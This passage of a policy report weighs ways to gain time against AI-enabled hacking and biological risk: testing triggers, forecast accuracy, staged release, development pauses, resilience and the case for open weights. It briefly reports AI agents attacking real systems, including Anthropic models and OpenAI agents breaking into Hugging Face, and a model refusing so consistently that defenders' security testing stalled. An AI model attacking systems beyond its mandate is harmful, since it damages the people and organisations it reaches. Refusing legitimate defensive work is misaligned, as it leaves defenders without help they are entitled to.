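Newer policies mostly drop the fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 version ties tests to planned releases, while Google DeepMind's later versions call for an alert when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. Anthropic's February 2026 version relies on risk reports every three to six months. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose their own triggers for testing, such as a stage of development or an amount of computation, and calls for a safety margin in their risk limits. Flexible rules can account for progress that computation does not measure, but outsiders find it harder to check whether a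 company has followed them.

The main objection, raised by Barnett and Thiergart, is that a dangerous ability can emerge between two rounds of testing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A sixfold margin would not have covered that lead, because it allows for only about five and a half months of growth. Tests during training reduce this risk, as they did when Anthropic noticed early signs of Mythos Preview's ability, but they help defenders outside the company only if it tells them.

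### How well forecasts have done

A good forecast could allow preparations to start before any model has the ability, which is why Toner's adaptation buffer begins with a forecast. In biology, the best-known forecast was several years too late. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of specialists in biology and biosecurity, who predicted when AI would match a strong team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median specialist expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that had helped to create the test, checked existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025.

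Anyone who had planned around the specialists' median forecast would have started about five years late. But they were forecasting when AI would do well on a test, and the laboratory trial found that models from the same year gave novices little benefit. The specialists' large error about the test is weaker evidence of how well they can predict when novices could make a virus.

Forecasts of hacking ability have missed by months rather than years, and forecasters often seem to have underestimated how fast test scores would rise. Both GLM-5.3 and the first success on Zero Energy came sooner than expected. Forecasters may also have overestimated how quickly damage would follow, as Lambert argued about the warnings over Mythos Preview.

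These are a few memorable cases, and nobody has scored a representative set of forecasts about dangerous abilities. Still, the cases suggest that defenders should start before an ability is more likely than not to arrive. A hospital that needs a year to separate its medical devices from its office network has good reason to begin when there is a one-in-ten chance that attackers will have the ability within that year. The drawback is that a hospital following this rule would often spend the money before it needed to. Forecasts are therefore most useful for work that would be worthwhile anyway.

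### Withholding a model or releasing it in stages

A developer can also gain time by restricting access to a model that already exists. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with giving trusted defenders a head start, although nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction.

Commey asks whom such a restriction delays, since well-funded attackers can get a similar model in other ways. With the illustrative values in Commey's model, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year of restriction, compared with 50% of defenders. An open release at the start would therefore give the ability to the 50% of defenders and the 39% of sophisticated attackers who would otherwise still lack it after that year.

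This looks like an argument for release until one adds amateurs, nearly all of whom would gain from it. Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access for as long as the developer chooses
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate open release with default safeguards
- immediate open release with minimal restrictions

Each can be best, depending on how much harm amateurs would do, how useful the model is to defenders, and how much it matters that nobody can recall published weights.

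Commey's model also helps to judge how long selected defenders need early access. Without a public release, they finish before attackers find a substitute with probability *m* / (*m* + *a*), where *m* and *a* are the rates at which defenders finish and attackers succeed. If a public release follows after a time *t*, defenders have to finish before that date too, and the probability falls to

**m / (m + a) × (1 − exp(−(m + a) × t))**

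The table assumes that defenders need five months on average and sophisticated attackers about twelve and a half. Both figures are close to Commey's illustrative values.

| Time before public release | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 6 weeks | 23% |
| 20 weeks | 52% |
| 1 year | 69% |
| No public release | 72% |

In this model, withholding weights for two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, achieves little. Extending the restriction from 20 weeks to a year adds 17 percentage points, but extending it further adds almost nothing because attackers will often have found another route by then. The percentages are only as reliable as the assumed rates, and real defenders would protect some systems before others instead of finishing all at once.

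One company's restraint also does not bind its competitors. Axios noted in August that Chinese developers were training open-weight models to be better at hacking while some American laboratories slowed their releases. A restriction can therefore gain at most about as much time as the next developer needs to catch up, which AISI and Barry measured at four to seven months for hacking.

### Slower development

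Some people want developers to slow down before they create more dangerous models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. They argued that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive also called for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

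Companies have shown that they can briefly pause training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents in which its models attacked real systems. Another leading laboratory had already disclosed a similar pause.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,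 reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, used their model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

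The six-week figure measures how much later one stage of one model begins, while the forecasters estimated when dangerous abilities will arrive. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods. The same model gives more weight to waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

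| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later, once | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI can fully automate AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI can do nearly all office work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI can fully automate AI research | about 2 months |
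| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and concluded that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had hoped for. None of these estimates is specific to hacking or biology, and all depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

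Delaying training doesn't necessarily lengthen the warning interval. If a company trains a model six weeks later, it also learns of any dangerous ability six weeks later. Attackers may get a similar ability six weeks later too, which would leave the interval unchanged. Defenders still benefit if they already expect the ability and use the six weeks to prepare, so a delay works best with a good forecast.

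The most common objection to slowing development is that rivals would use the time to catch up. Amodei considers stopping development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for developers that depend on American models but not for those that make their own advances, and nobody has measured the effect. Lifland expects making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A slowdown that long would far outlast the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

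### Resilience

Defenders can also make attacks less damaging, which helps even if the warning comes too late. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups protective measures by when they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes harmful use of AI harder or less worthwhile, for example by detecting intruders and punishing attackers. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

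Like Toner, they argue that controlling access becomes harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3 used.

Some resilience measures work against flaws that nobody has found yet. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which removes whole groups of vulnerabilities. Backups, divided networks and the ability to run equipment by hand also help, no matter how the attacker got in. A hospital that can restore its records in a day loses much less to an attack than one that needs a month, even if both had the same unpatched flaw.

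The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the virology milestone. They thought mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models would reduce the second figure to 0.4%. These estimates are opinions, and the same specialists had just misjudged the milestone's date by years, but the estimates suggest that governments and companies could still prevent most of the added risk.

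Resilience also takes time to build. Rewriting old software takes years, and organisations rarely want to pay for protection against an attack that may never come. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help people think of measures and do not assess how well each would work.

### The case for broad access

Supporters of open release think broad access would shorten defenders' response time by more than restricting access lengthens the warning. Their best practical example is Hugging Face's use of the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A defender with the weights can use the model immediately, keep sensitive data in-house and adapt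 the model without its developer's permission.

Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. SaferAI found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused requests so consistently that SaferAI's hacking benchmark could not be completed, while GLM-5.2 refused none. Someone testing their own company's network may have to make the same requests as an attacker, and a small organisation may not qualify for a programme that would lift the restrictions.

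Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated because criminals who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, can change tactics in a week, and hospitals cannot adapt that quickly. The patching figures support this objection. In 2025 most organisations did not fix all the catalogued flaws they knew about, and access to a better model would not have given them more staff or maintenance windows.

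The argument for openness is strongest for software developers and security teams that can repair their own code. Their main obstacle can be the lack of a capable model, and Anthropic's Claude Security customers showed how quickly such teams can work once they have one. However, those customers used a closed model on general sale, so broad access is possible without publishing the weights. An AI company could sell a model widely and still block accounts that attack other people's systems, although privacy-conscious defenders would have to send the company their code.
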